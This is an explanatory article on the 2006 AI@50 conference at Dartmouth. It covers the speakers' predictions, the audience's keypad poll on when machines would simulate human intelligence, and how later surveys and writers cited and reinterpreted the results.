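# The 2006 AI@50 conference at Dartmouth and its poll on human-level AI

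## Who organised AI@50, who came and what the speakers predicted

AI@50, formally "The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference: The Next Fifty Years", was held at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, from 13 to 15 July 2006. It marked the 50th anniversary of the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence, the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name and that most histories treat as its beginning. The audience voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% answered that it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% that it would never happen. The vote later came up in discussions of how soon experts expect human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the range of mental abilities. Its value as evidence depends partly on who attended the conference.

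### The 1956 workshop

The workshop was John McCarthy's idea. As a young mathematics professor at Dartmouth, he had been editing a volume of papers, *Automata Studies*, with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He was disappointed that few of the submissions had anything to do with making machines behave intelligently. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, an account he wrote in October 2006, McCarthy recalls choosing the term "artificial intelligence" to "nail the flag to the mast", so that the participants would stay focused on the subject.

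In August 1955 McCarthy, Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed the IBM 701 computer, asked the Rockefeller Foundation for money to bring ten people together for two months. They proposed to work from the conjecture that one could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so exactly that a machine could simulate it. The AI@50 poll borrowed those words half a century later. Dartmouth College (2006) also printed the sentence at the front of the conference programme, but called it the "goal proposed for AI" and dropped the words "in principle". These small changes bear on the poll because they turned a conjecture about what was possible into something people expect to achieve, which makes it natural to ask them when.

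The 1956 workshop achieved less than McCarthy had wanted. Judith Hertog reports in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* that the foundation granted only half of the $14,000 the four men had requested, and that McCarthy had hoped to have a model of a thinking machine nearly ready to program by that summer. McCarthy said the main trouble was that the participants had their own research agendas and came for different parts of the summer, so the joint work he had planned never happened. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stayed only a few days but were still the stars, because they brought the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. McCarthy thought the summer's main result was the concept of AI as a branch of science. It did not produce the breakthrough towards human-level AI that he had hoped for, and in 2006 he believed that such a breakthrough still needed new ideas.

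### Organisers and funders

James Moor, a Dartmouth philosopher, directed AI@50, and the programme lists Brock Brower and Carey Heckman as his steering committee. Dartmouth College's *Remembering James Moor, Trailblazing Scholar in the Philosophy of Computing* describes Moor, who died in 2024, as a pioneer of computer and AI ethics. At the time of the conference he edited the journal *Minds and Machines*. Brower wrote about AI, and Heckman was an adjunct professor of philosophy. All three were closer to observers of AI than builders of it, but their fifteen-member advisory committee included the computer scientist Hany Farid and the engineer George Cybenko.

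*The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) gives the conference three aims: to celebrate the 1956 workshop, to assess how far AI had come, and to project where it was going or ought to go. The article, published in *AI Magazine* that December, is the closest thing to an official account of the event, though it leaves out the poll. In its five pages, Moor paraphrases most speakers in a sentence or two and many not at all.

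Money for the conference came from the offices of Dartmouth's provost and dean of the faculty, the Frederick B. Whittemore and General Electric foundations, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense. DARPA gave $200,000, according to *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*, a report in the student newspaper The Dartmouth. Turning Technologies, a company in Youngstown, Ohio, supplied the TurningPoint audience response system used for the vote. With this system, people answer multiple-choice questions on handheld wireless keypads and see the totals.

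In return for its funding, DARPA wanted a report. According to a 2007 copy of Wikipedia's *AI@50*, the report was to analyse progress on AI's original challenges and say whether they had proved easier or harder than first thought, and why. It was also to record what participants believed were the major challenges of the next 50 years and the breakthroughs needed to meet them, and to relate all this to trends in neighbouring subjects such as control theory, statistics and optimisation. Keypad votes would have been a convenient way to collect participants' beliefs, but it is unclear whether the organisers ran them for DARPA. Wikipedia's editors were still waiting for the report in 2007, and it does not seem to have been published since. If someone did write it, it may contain a fuller record of the polling than any public source.

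### Who came

More than 100 researchers and scholars attended, according to Dartmouth College's *The Research Conference Where AI Began*. Five of them had been at the 1956 workshop: McCarthy, Minsky, Oliver Selfridge, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. Shannon, Rochester, Newell and Simon had died.

The programme lists 27 further speakers. Geoffrey Hinton came from Toronto with Simon Osindero to talk about neural networks. Stuart Russell came from Berkeley, Rodney Brooks and Leslie Pack Kaelbling from MIT, Peter Norvig from Google and Eric Horvitz from Microsoft Research. Sessions covered vision, reasoning, language, robots and games. On the Friday evening, Charles Holland, a DARPA official, gave the agency's perspective. Some speakers came from outside AI, including David Mumford, a mathematician, Terry Sejnowski, who worked on the brain, and Sherry Turkle, who studied how people relate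 to machines.

Speakers presented the submitted papers on Saturday afternoon, and many of them were philosophers. Vincent Müller, who later surveyed AI researchers' timelines with Nick Bostrom, asked whether AI could do without internal representations of the world. Selmer Bringsjord presented a "logicist manifesto", Eric Steinhart spoke about surviving death as a "digital ghost", and Marcello Guarini spoke about ethical reasoning. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, reviewed the state of machine ethics. J. Storrs Hall analysed whether an AI system could keep improving itself indefinitely. Moor's journal published several of these papers the next year.

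DARPA also paid for younger people to attend. The programme thanks the agency for making it possible to invite 25 postdocs, while Moor writes of several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students. Both may be right, since the programme does not count graduate students and was printed before the conference. Either figure is a sizeable part of an audience of little more than 100. The Dartmouth reported that younger scientists and postdoctoral fellows gave most of the presentations, which seems inconsistent with a programme full of established professors. Moor told the newspaper that the aim was to "kind of pass the torch", and in his article he hoped that some of the students would present their own work at the centenary in 2056. Dartmouth College marked the seventieth anniversary in October 2026 with its *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference*.

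### What divided the speakers

After fifty years the field still had no general theory of intelligence or learning, and Moor reports that speakers disagreed about where to look for one and whether to look at all. McCarthy still favoured logic, and Ronald Brachman defended the founders' idea that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Mumford replied that probabilistic methods had gradually displaced logic, which he found brittle, and Eugene Charniak said that statistics had taken over language processing "because it works". Speakers also disagreed about psychology. Pat Langley wanted AI to go back to studying how people think, since he saw no other way to human-level AI, whereas Norvig pointed to what search over huge amounts of web data could do without psychology, such as a system that translated between Arabic and English tolerably well although none of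 the research staff spoke Arabic. The other dispute was over neural networks. Osindero, presenting his work with Hinton, described more powerful ones, and Sejnowski and Richard Granger argued that a decade of discoveries about the brain offered good hints for building intelligent machines. Minsky had given up neural networks before the 1956 workshop because he thought other approaches would get further. Moor took all this disagreement as a sign of health and quoted Nils Nilsson's line about many routes to the summit. It could equally be a reason for caution about dates, because people who disagree about how to reach human-level AI will find it hard to say how long it will take.

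### The predictions for 2056

Moor reports what the five veterans of 1956 said when asked what AI would be like in another 50 years. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured. Selfridge expected that computers would by then plan more and have something like feelings, but would still fall short of human level. More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination, and he hoped people would always keep control of them. Solomonoff, by contrast, thought really smart machines were not far off. He saw the danger as political, because computing gives a great deal of power to individuals and governments who might misuse it. Solomonoff, then 80, told The Dartmouth that he expected a lot of progress in the next few years.

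In Moor's account, Minsky gave no date. He said progress depended on a few bright researchers following their own ideas instead of repeating their advisers' work. Too few students were doing that, he said, and were instead going into business or law.

Of the four founders who took a position, two leaned towards human-level AI within 50 years and two leaned against it. The founders were therefore much more hopeful than the audience, fewer than a fifth of whom expected a full simulation of human intelligence within 50 years. The comparison is rough because the founders were not all talking about the same thing. Bradbury (2006), in *It's a no-brainer*, a piece for *The Independent*, takes McCarthy's "human-level AI" to mean a machine that really has a mind. More was talking about imagination, and Solomonoff about "really smart" machines, which could fall well short of a complete simulation of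 human intelligence.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author, made by far the boldest prediction. In his solo session on the Friday afternoon, "The Future of the Future", he argued that we can be confident a machine will pass the Turing test within 25 years. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Moor writes that many at the conference disagreed with Kurzweil.

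Kurzweil gave a talk with nearly the same title the next day, at a symposium for fellows of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, give a fair idea of what the Dartmouth audience must have heard. He said that the power of information technology doubles every year, as does the spatial resolution of models of the brain, and that people underestimate where this leads because an exponential curve looks like a straight line over a short stretch. Since fast hardware alone does not make a mind, he proposed to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. He thought this was manageable because the genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information, so the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished organ. As a sign of progress, he cited a simulation of the cerebellum with more than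 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. He answered the objection that exponential growth always stops somewhere, as it did for the rabbits in Australia, by saying that computing has limits too but that they are not very limiting.

McCarthy criticised Kurzweil at the same symposium on 16 July, the day after AI@50 ended. Chao and Aggarwal took down one of his headings as "When will we have human-level AI? Kurzweil's blunder", but recorded no argument under it. The next items in their notes are unsolved problems, beginning with how to do nonmonotonic reasoning in general. In such reasoning, conclusions may have to be withdrawn when more facts come in, as when one assumes that a bird can fly and then learns that it is a penguin. McCarthy wrote that autumn that human-level AI of the logical kind would need nonmonotonic reasoning, that nobody had found a sufficiently general way to do it, and that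 there was still no well-accepted, plausible plan for reaching human-level AI of any kind. Kurzweil's blunder was presumably to predict the date of discoveries from trends in hardware. One can use a doubling rate to estimate roughly when a computer of a given power will be affordable, but not when someone will have the missing idea, unless copying the brain makes that idea unnecessary. Kurzweil's case depended most on copying the brain, which was also the part with the least support in 2006. Still, McCarthy thought human-level AI likely by 2056, so the two men differed more over confidence and timing than over whether it would come.

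Moor had in mind Simon's prediction that a computer would be chess champion within 10 years. A computer did become champion, but it took about 40 years, so the precedent gives both sides a little support.

Kurzweil still gave 2029 as his date eleven years later, when Thompson (2017) interviewed him for *Wired* in *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*. He explained that he considers the Turing test a valid test of the full range of human intelligence, so he treats passing it as equivalent to reaching human-level AI. Brower, of the steering committee, was more cautious about what a machine's performance proves. He told Bradbury that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was an "idiot savant" with no mental state. Kurzweil also told Thompson that the consensus at AI@50 had been 50 years, compared with his own estimate of 23, but attendees'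 keypad votes were more pessimistic than the consensus he described.

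## What the audience was asked and how it voted

The organisers asked the audience 12 questions on the first day, 17 on the second and 10 on the third. Dartmouth College wrote in the programme that the conference used the keypad system "extensively". The question counts come from Müller and Bostrom (2016). Their paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews earlier polls before presenting its own survey. It includes full results, supplied by the organisers, for three of the first day's questions and leaves out the other 36.

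Voters used keypads to pick one answer from a fixed list and could not attach a probability to it. None of the three published lists includes "don't know", so anyone who was unsure had to guess or not vote. Some evidently did not vote, since the totals range from 89 to 123.

McCarthy and Minsky opened the first day, Thursday 13 July. Richard Granger spoke after lunch on "From Brain Circuits to Mind Manufacture", a topic close to two of the three questions. It is unclear whether people voted before or after Granger's talk. Kurzweil did not speak until Friday afternoon, so the first day's votes were not a response to his talk, although many in the room probably knew his views from his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*.

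### The simulation question

People usually quote the result from question 3. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines "will be able to" simulate both learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence", wording they had adapted from the 1956 conjecture.

| Answer | Votes | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% | 6 |
| Between 11 and 25 years | 3 | 2% | 9 |
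| Between 26 and 50 years | 14 | 11% | 23 |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% | 73 |
| Never | 50 | 41% | 123 |

Of the 123 voters, 23 (19%) chose a date within 50 years, including nine (7%) who chose one within 25 years. The next day, Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years.

The median answer was "more than 50 years". If the 123 votes are ordered from earliest to latest, with "never" at the end, the median is the 62nd. The first 23 votes are for dates within 50 years and the next 50 are for "more than 50 years", so the 62nd is in the second group. The median is the same without the "never" votes, since 50 of the remaining 73 voters (68%) chose "more than 50 years". It would have been "never" if 12 more voters had switched to that answer, whereas 39 would have had to switch to an earlier date to bring it within 50 years.

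The median does not correspond to any particular year. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a poll comparison from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, lists the median as more than 50 years and puts 2056 beside it, but 2056 is only the start of that category. People who expected success in 2060 would have pressed the same key as people who expected it in 3000.

### The meaning of "the earliest"

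Read literally, the simulation question is about the earliest date at which the voter thinks machines might manage the simulation, which is normally sooner than the voter's best guess. Someone who saw a 10% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2090 should have answered "between 26 and 50 years", even though their best guess was more than 80 years away.

Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013 suggests how much the answers depend on the probability people have in mind. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Their 170 respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI existing, and the medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Measured from the time of the survey, those years roughly match the AI@50 answers "within 10 years", "between 26 and 50 years" and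 "more than 50 years". The same group would therefore have chosen three different answers, depending on how probable they thought HLMI had to be by the date they gave. The number who answered "never" also rose with the probability, from 2 people at 10% to 7 at 50% and 28 at 90%. A question about the earliest date is closest to the 10% version.

If the AI@50 voters took "the earliest" literally, they were more pessimistic than the percentages suggest. A hundred of the 123 would have been saying that machines had no real chance of simulating human intelligence by 2056, and half of those would have been saying that there was no real chance at any date. It seems unlikely that all of them were that confident when people in their field still disagreed about its basic methods. Many probably understood the question as "when will machines first be able to do this?" and gave their best guess. The wording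 encourages that reading, since a question about mere possibility would use "could" instead of "will be able to".

AI Impacts paraphrases the question as "When will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?", omitting the word "earliest". It also says that nobody knows exactly how people interpret questions about when something will happen, and that they may answer with the date at which they see a 50% chance. A person's best guess cannot be earlier than the earliest date they think possible, so however the voters understood the question, at most 23 of them had a best guess within 50 years, and the median best guess was later than 2056.

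### The two questions about the brain

Questions 5 and 6 were about neuroscience. In question 5, voters gave the earliest date at which people would understand "the basic operations (mental steps) of the human brain" well enough to create a "machine simulation of human thought". In question 6, they did the same for "the architecture of the brain (how its organizational control is structured)". The two questions had different lists of answers.

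| Mental steps | Votes | Architecture | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today (we already understand enough) | 5 (6%) | (no such answer) | |
| Within the next 10 years | 11 (12%) | Within 10 years | 12 (11%) |
| Within the next 25 years | 9 (10%) | Between 11 and 25 years | 15 (14%) |
| Within the next 50 years | 19 (21%) | Between 26 and 50 years | 24 (22%) |
| Within the next 100 years or more | 26 (29%) | More than 50 years | 44 (40%) |
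| Never (we will never understand enough) | 19 (21%) | Never | 15 (14%) |
| Total | 89 | Total | 110 |

The audience was far more hopeful on these two questions. On mental steps, 44 of 89 voters expected enough understanding within 50 years, one vote short of a majority, so the median falls in the "100 years or more" category. On architecture, 51 of 110 expected it within 50 years. Both medians move to within 50 years if the "never" votes are excluded, unlike the median on the simulation question.

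| | Simulation | Mental steps | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19% | 49% | 46% |
| Later than 50 years | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 21% | 14% |
| Median answer | Later than 50 years | Later than 50 years | Later than 50 years |
| Median without "never" | Later than 50 years | Within 50 years | Within 50 years |

### Why the answers differ

Almost half the voters expected that within 50 years people would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought, but fewer than a fifth expected a machine that simulates human intelligence in that time. These results are hard to reconcile, because understanding the brain that well is one way to get such a machine. There may be other ways, such as the statistical methods that Norvig and Charniak described at the conference, so one would expect the machine no later than the understanding plus the time needed to build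 it.

The time needed to build a simulation explains some of this. A voter might have expected neuroscientists to know enough by 2050 and engineers to need another 20 years, and so answered "within 50 years" about the brain and "more than 50 years" about the simulation. But building time doesn't explain why "never" was three times as common on simulation as on architecture, unless some voters thought that nobody would bother to build one. The share who answered "more than 50 years" was almost the same on both questions, at 41% and 40%. About a quarter of the audience may therefore have answered "within 50 years" on architecture and "never" on simulation. But the totals would be the same if that many people had moved from "within 50 years" to "more than 50 years" while as many others moved from "more than 50 years" to "never".

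The difference in turnout does not explain the gap either. Fewer people voted on the brain questions, which could only have lowered the counts, yet about twice as many chose a date within 50 years (44 and 51, compared with 23).

If the 123 people who voted on simulation were everyone with a keypad, at least 22 of the 50 who answered "never" must have expected people to understand the brain's architecture well enough one day to simulate human thought. They thought this even though they also thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Thirteen of the 123 did not vote on architecture and 15 people answered "never" on it, so these two groups account for at most 28 of the 50. The minimum of 22 falls by one for each person who voted on architecture but skipped the simulation question, and the number of keypads is unknown. On mental steps, where 34 fewer people voted,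 abstentions alone could explain the whole drop in "never" votes.

If the organisers asked the questions in numerical order, the number of voters fell from 123 to 89 and then rose to 110, so at least 21 people who voted on architecture had not voted on mental steps. These people may have found the list of answers confusing. Read literally, "Within the next 100 years or more" makes little sense because it includes every future date.

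Voters chose from the same five answers on simulation and on architecture, so the options cannot explain why 19% picked an early date for simulation and 46% did for architecture. The question on mental steps had an extra early answer, "today", but only five people chose it. Without them, 39 of 84 voters (46%) chose a date within 50 years, the same share as for architecture. The odd wording of the late answer could still have pushed some people towards "never".

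According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested that people may have taken the question to be partly about whether machines could be conscious. This would explain the "never" votes well, because someone who thinks that machines cannot have experiences would not expect more time to change that. Such thinking was present at the conference, where Brower, who helped to organise it, belittled Deep Blue for having no mental state.

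The first of two difficulties with this explanation is the word "simulate". The philosopher John Searle denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. In a passage reproduced in Closer To Truth's *AI Consciousness*, he warned against supposing that "if you simulate it, you duplicate it". On his view, even a perfect simulation of the brain need not be conscious. A voter who agreed with him could consistently have expected a full simulation by 2050 and no conscious computer program ever. But people voted quickly, by pressing a key, and not everyone in the audience will have drawn that distinction.

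The other difficulty is that the brain questions were about simulating "human thought". People who regard consciousness as part of intelligence would presumably regard it as part of thought too, so they should have answered "never" to those questions about as often. Muehlhauser's suggestion is therefore right only if "every other aspect of human intelligence" made people think of consciousness and "human thought" did not. That is possible, since "every" encourages people to look for exceptions, and "mental steps" sounds more like reasoning than experience.

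But the word "every" could have had this effect even if no voter was thinking of consciousness. A voter who expected machines to reason, see and speak as well as people by 2040, but never to have a sense of humour, would have had to answer "never". The date for all of human intelligence is the date for its hardest part, and there were many candidates. Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination, and Minsky's talk on the morning of the vote was about emotion. "Human thought" is a narrower target, or at least a vaguer one, and it is easier to imagine a machine that simulates thought in some sense than one that leaves nothing out. This seems the most natural explanation of the gap, although some voters may well have had consciousness in mind as the exception.

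It is also possible that the voters had no settled view and responded to how each question was framed. A later survey of machine learning researchers shows how large such effects can be. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the researchers saw a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks within 45 years. AI Impacts notes that the median dates were at least 2056 when questions like this one asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but at least 2106 when the researchers were asked about automating occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together, and neither question concerned consciousness. Similarly, the brain questions may have made people at AI@50 think of neuroscience, which was advancing steadily, while the simulation question may have made them think of an artificial person, which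 nobody knew how to build.

The published totals cannot distinguish between these last three explanations. Worries about consciousness, the breadth of "every aspect" and the effect of framing would all produce fewer early dates and more "never" votes on simulation, which is what happened. A record of each keypad's answers would show how many people combined an early date for understanding the brain with "never" for the simulation, but not why. To find out why, the organisers would have had to ask whether a machine could do everything an intelligent person does without being conscious. They may have asked this, but Müller and Bostrom's paper does not include the wording of the other 36 questions.

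## How the result became public and who cited it

The organisers never published the votes, and Moor left them out of his article in *AI Magazine*. For years, the only source for the result was an attendee's notes. Most later accounts seem to derive from those notes, even though a better record has been in print since 2016.

### The notes from the conference

Meg Houston Maker posted notes online about several of the sessions. The 2007 copy of Wikipedia's article links to her summaries of the talks, then to a "First Polling Question", five more in order and a "Final Polling Question". The audience voted on 39 questions, not the seven a reader would infer from that list, so Maker either picked out the ones that interested her or wrote a single post for each round of voting.

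Her notes are probably the record that AI Impacts later used, since AI Impacts also counts seven questions. It cites a page on a site called Engaging Experience and links to a copy that the Internet Archive saved in July 2011. That copy was available when AI Impacts published its account in December 2014, but had become inaccessible by the time AI Impacts last updated the account, in December 2020. The loss matters because Müller and Bostrom printed the results of only three questions, so if Maker recorded seven, they left out at least four.

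### The first uses of the result

The result appeared in *h+*, a transhumanist magazine, in February 2010. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) described their survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with broad abilities like a person's instead of skill at one task. Near the end, they compared their findings with two earlier polls. One was a 2007 online poll by the futurist Bruce Klein, with 888 responses. The other was the AI@50 poll, which they described as a "seven-question poll" of a "handpicked group of academic AI researchers", most of whom did not work on AGI.

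They gave the question in the same shortened form that AI Impacts later used, and reported only the two 41% shares, for "more than 50 years" and "never". They may not have shortened it themselves, because AI Impacts could still have read the archived notes and taken the wording from them. Maker may have paraphrased the question she saw on the screen, and everyone after her may have copied the paraphrase.

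Goertzel and his co-authors then said that their results broadly agreed with both earlier polls. They wrote that all three suggested that "significant numbers of interested, informed individuals" thought AGI at the human level or beyond was likely around the middle of the century, and plausibly sooner. That conclusion fits poorly with the AI@50 poll, in which they had just reported that 82% answered "more than 50 years" or "never".

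Within a month, a blogger responded in *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010), a post on *Apocalyptic AI*. The blogger added up the two shares and called the conclusion "simply without merit", pointing out that "more than 50 years" covers a very long stretch of time and that people who go to an AGI conference are the most likely to believe in AGI. The blogger did agree with the article that the idea of human-level AI arriving soon had become culturally important enough to take seriously, whether or not it was true.

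The full counts mostly support the blogger. The phrase "significant numbers" is defensible, since 23 of the 123 voters expected a full simulation of human intelligence by 2056. The claim of broad agreement is much harder to defend, because most of the people at AGI-09 expected human-level AI within a few decades and most of the people at AI@50 did not. Goertzel and his co-authors had found a disagreement between people who worked on AGI and a wider group of academics, which was arguably more interesting than the consensus they reported.

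Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel then published the scholarly version of the survey, *How long until human-level AI?*, in January 2011. AI Impacts lists it as another description of part of the AI@50 poll, but its abstract relies only on the AGI-09 answers. The abstract concludes that the possibility of human-level AI in the near term "should be given serious consideration", a more modest claim than the magazine's and one that does not depend on the Dartmouth poll.

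Luke Muehlhauser was more sceptical. He described the poll in a footnote to *When Will AI Be Created?*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in May 2013, and doubted whether the voters were experts and whether they had all understood the question the same way. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he argued more broadly for uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive, because surveys are unreliable, faster hardware is not enough without the right software, and progress in software may come in jumps.

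### Two accounts of the poll

Müller and Bostrom got their figures from Moor and Heckman, and Müller had attended the conference. They published a short version of their paper in the newsletter *AI Matters* in 2014 and the full chapter, with the counts, in 2016. The chapter has been on the preprint server arXiv since August 2025. Their account differs from AI Impacts' account in several ways.

| | AI Impacts | Müller and Bostrom |
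|---|---|---|
| Questions in the poll | 7 | 39 |
| Voters on the simulation question | Unknown | 123 |
| What the question asked for | "When" | "The earliest" date |
| What would do the simulating | "Computers" | "Machines" |
| What they would simulate | "Every aspect of human intelligence" | "Learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" |
| Answers reported | "More than 50 years" and "never" | All five |
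| Where the figures came from | A web page, now inaccessible | The organisers |

Müller and Bostrom clearly had the better source. AI Impacts calls the poll "seemingly informal" and says it does not know how many people attended or voted. The two accounts could both be right about the number of questions if AI Impacts counted only the ones Maker had written up. They cannot both be right about the wording, and the organisers' version is the better one to quote.

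Both accounts give 41% for each of the two late answers. This agreement is limited confirmation, because the keypad system displays the totals to the room and Maker could have copied down the same figures that the organisers later passed on to Müller and Bostrom. It does make it unlikely that anyone made a mistake in passing on the percentages.

Müller and Bostrom say that the results had not been published before, which is true of the organisers' figures, but the two headline percentages had already been online for years. The older account also remained online after their chapter appeared. In December 2020, four years after the counts were published, AI Impacts' page on AI@50 still described a poll with seven questions and an unknown number of voters. AI Impacts knew the chapter, since its page *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* uses it to describe the people who took part in Müller and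 Bostrom's own survey.

### How "more than 50 years" became "the 2050s"

The result lost more detail when AI Impacts put it in a table with other surveys of when human-level AI would arrive. In the row for AI@50, AI Impacts gives no number of voters and describes the participants only as "AI conf". In the text below the table, it correctly says the median was later than 2056. But in the summary at the top of the page, it says three surveys asked for predictions without probabilities, and that two of them had medians "in the 2050s" and one in 2085.

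The survey with the 2085 median is Bainbridge's from 2005, so the other two must be AI@50 and Klein's poll. Neither had a median clearly in the 2050s. The table puts Klein's between 2030 and 2050, and placing AI@50's in the 2050s is a mistake because "more than 50 years" has no upper limit.

The table also has no place for people who answered "never". Leaving them out makes little difference to the median for some surveys, such as Müller and Bostrom's, where only 4% of respondents answered "never" at the 50% level. But at AI@50, 41% answered "never". If all 123 voters had chosen "more than 50 years", the row in the table would look exactly the same, although the audience would have expressed a quite different view on whether human-level AI was possible.

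Any single figure loses some detail, but "later than 2056" is at least an accurate median. The retellings all err toward earlier dates. Goertzel and his co-authors cited the poll in support of a date around the middle of the century, the summary by AI Impacts moved it into the 2050s, and Kurzweil later spoke of a consensus of 50 years. Fifty years is easy to remember because it was in the title of the conference and marked the boundary between two of the answers, but most voters chose answers beyond it.

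### Later reviews

Muehlhauser (2015) returned to the subject in a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was looking into the risks of advanced AI. He relied heavily on the surveys that AI Impacts had collected, but set most of them aside. He thought the participants in some were mostly not AI scientists, and those in others were mainly researchers or enthusiasts working towards human-level AI. Other surveys had not chosen their participants by any "objective" criterion, and his first example was "attendance at the AI@50 conference". He did not report how the audience had voted.

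He thought the only survey that avoided all these problems was the part of Müller and Bostrom's study sent to the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. A list based on citations is a reasonable choice over the audience of a single conference, but it was a weaker safeguard than it sounds because only 29 of the 100 scientists replied, and those 29 were self-selected.

AI@50 could still have been useful to Muehlhauser on another point, his suspicion that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years. Ten years is about the soonest that seems reasonable when nobody knows how to build it, and more than 50 feels overconfident unless one has particular obstacles in mind. Müller and Bostrom similarly say near the start of their paper that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when one asks.

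The votes printed a few pages later do not fit this pattern. Only 17 of the 123 voters chose a date between 11 and 50 years away, while 100 chose a later date or "never". The audience may have been unusual, but it may also have mattered that voters used keypads to choose a range instead of naming a year. Someone who has to write down a year may hesitate to put 2110, because it seems to claim a lot of knowledge about the next century, whereas pressing the key for "more than 50 years" commits the voter to much less. If that is the explanation, some of the clustering in other surveys comes from asking people to name a year. Nobody also asked the AI@50 audience for a year, so the vote cannot settle this, but it is a reason not to treat the clustering as a fixed habit of people who make AI predictions.

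By 2019 academic papers on forecasting had almost stopped mentioning the poll. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) introduces its own survey of people at three AI conferences with a short history of earlier surveys. The history begins with a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took in 1972 and mentions eleven more surveys since 2006, but the next one it names is from AGI-09. AI@50 is probably one of the eleven, because the table by AI Impacts has exactly eleven surveys from 2006 to 2017 if Müller and Bostrom's four groups count as one, and AI@50 is the earliest.

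Gruetzemacher and colleagues discussed only the four surveys that had been reported in academic outlets, so they had no reason to include the AI@50 keypad poll, which its organisers never wrote up. But the chapter they cited for one of the four, Müller and Bostrom's survey, contains the AI@50 counts.

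## How much the vote shows about expert opinion in 2006

People cite the AI@50 vote partly because few other surveys exist from that time. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the timing of human-level AI between 1972 and 2005. The vote is a good record of what 123 people in one room thought on 13 July 2006, but it is a weaker guide to expert opinion in general because of who was in the room and because each person could give only one answer.

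### Who voted

Anyone who attended could vote. The organisers have not published a breakdown by field or seniority, so the AI researchers' votes can't be separated from the philosophers'. Müller and Bostrom describe the audience as many prominent AI researchers, graduate students funded by DARPA, and "a few theoreticians". "A few" seems too low, given how many philosophers presented papers on the Saturday.

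The response rate is also unknown, but this is probably a minor problem. Dartmouth put attendance at more than 100, so the 123 votes may well have come from most of the attendees.

Muehlhauser's more serious objection concerns expertise. According to AI Impacts, he said that many of the voters were probably college students. However, the students known to have attended were graduate students and postdocs, and a postdoc in machine learning already has a doctorate in the subject. It is also unclear which way the less expert voters leaned. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, listed in AI Impacts' table, the 50% date for human-level AI was 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among non-experts. If the students at Dartmouth were similarly optimistic, excluding them would make the result more pessimistic.

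To see how much the students could matter, suppose that 36 of the 123 voters were students (an invented number). If all 36 answered "never", only 14 of the other 87 voters did (16%). If none of the students answered "never", 50 of the other 87 did (57%). Neither extreme is likely, but the published totals are consistent with both, so the 41% figure is weak evidence of how many established researchers thought the simulation was impossible.

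The doubts about 2056 are much more robust. Only 23 people chose a date within 50 years, and even if none of them was a student, they would be only 26% of the 87 non-students. Even if every student answered "more than 50 years" or "never", at least 78 of the 123 voters would have to have been students for a majority of the non-students to have expected a full simulation by 2056. The same arithmetic applies to excluding philosophers or any other group.

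### Why a margin of error would mislead

Muehlhauser also objected that attending a conference is not an objective criterion for choosing experts. One consequence is that the usual margin of error does not apply. For a share of 41% among 123 people, the standard formula gives

1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 123) ≈ 0.087,

or about 9 percentage points either way. That would put the true share of "never" between 32% and 50%.

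The formula assumes that the 123 people were picked at random from a larger population, which was not the case at AI@50. The organisers chose the speakers, DARPA paid for young researchers to come, and other people decided for themselves whether to attend. If the vote is used to estimate the views of AI researchers in general, the error from this selection could be far larger than 9 points, and adding more people of the same kind would not reduce it. If it is used only to describe the people at the conference, there is little sampling error, because most of them probably voted.

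Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) acknowledged this problem in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, which reports their own poll at a conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They called it an informal poll of a self-selected group and advised readers to take it "with a large grain of salt". They also mentioned visiting groups whose members presumably held similar views. The Dartmouth vote may have included such groups too, since some people had come with colleagues. Votes from people who have discussed AI with one another for years provide less information than the same number of votes from strangers.

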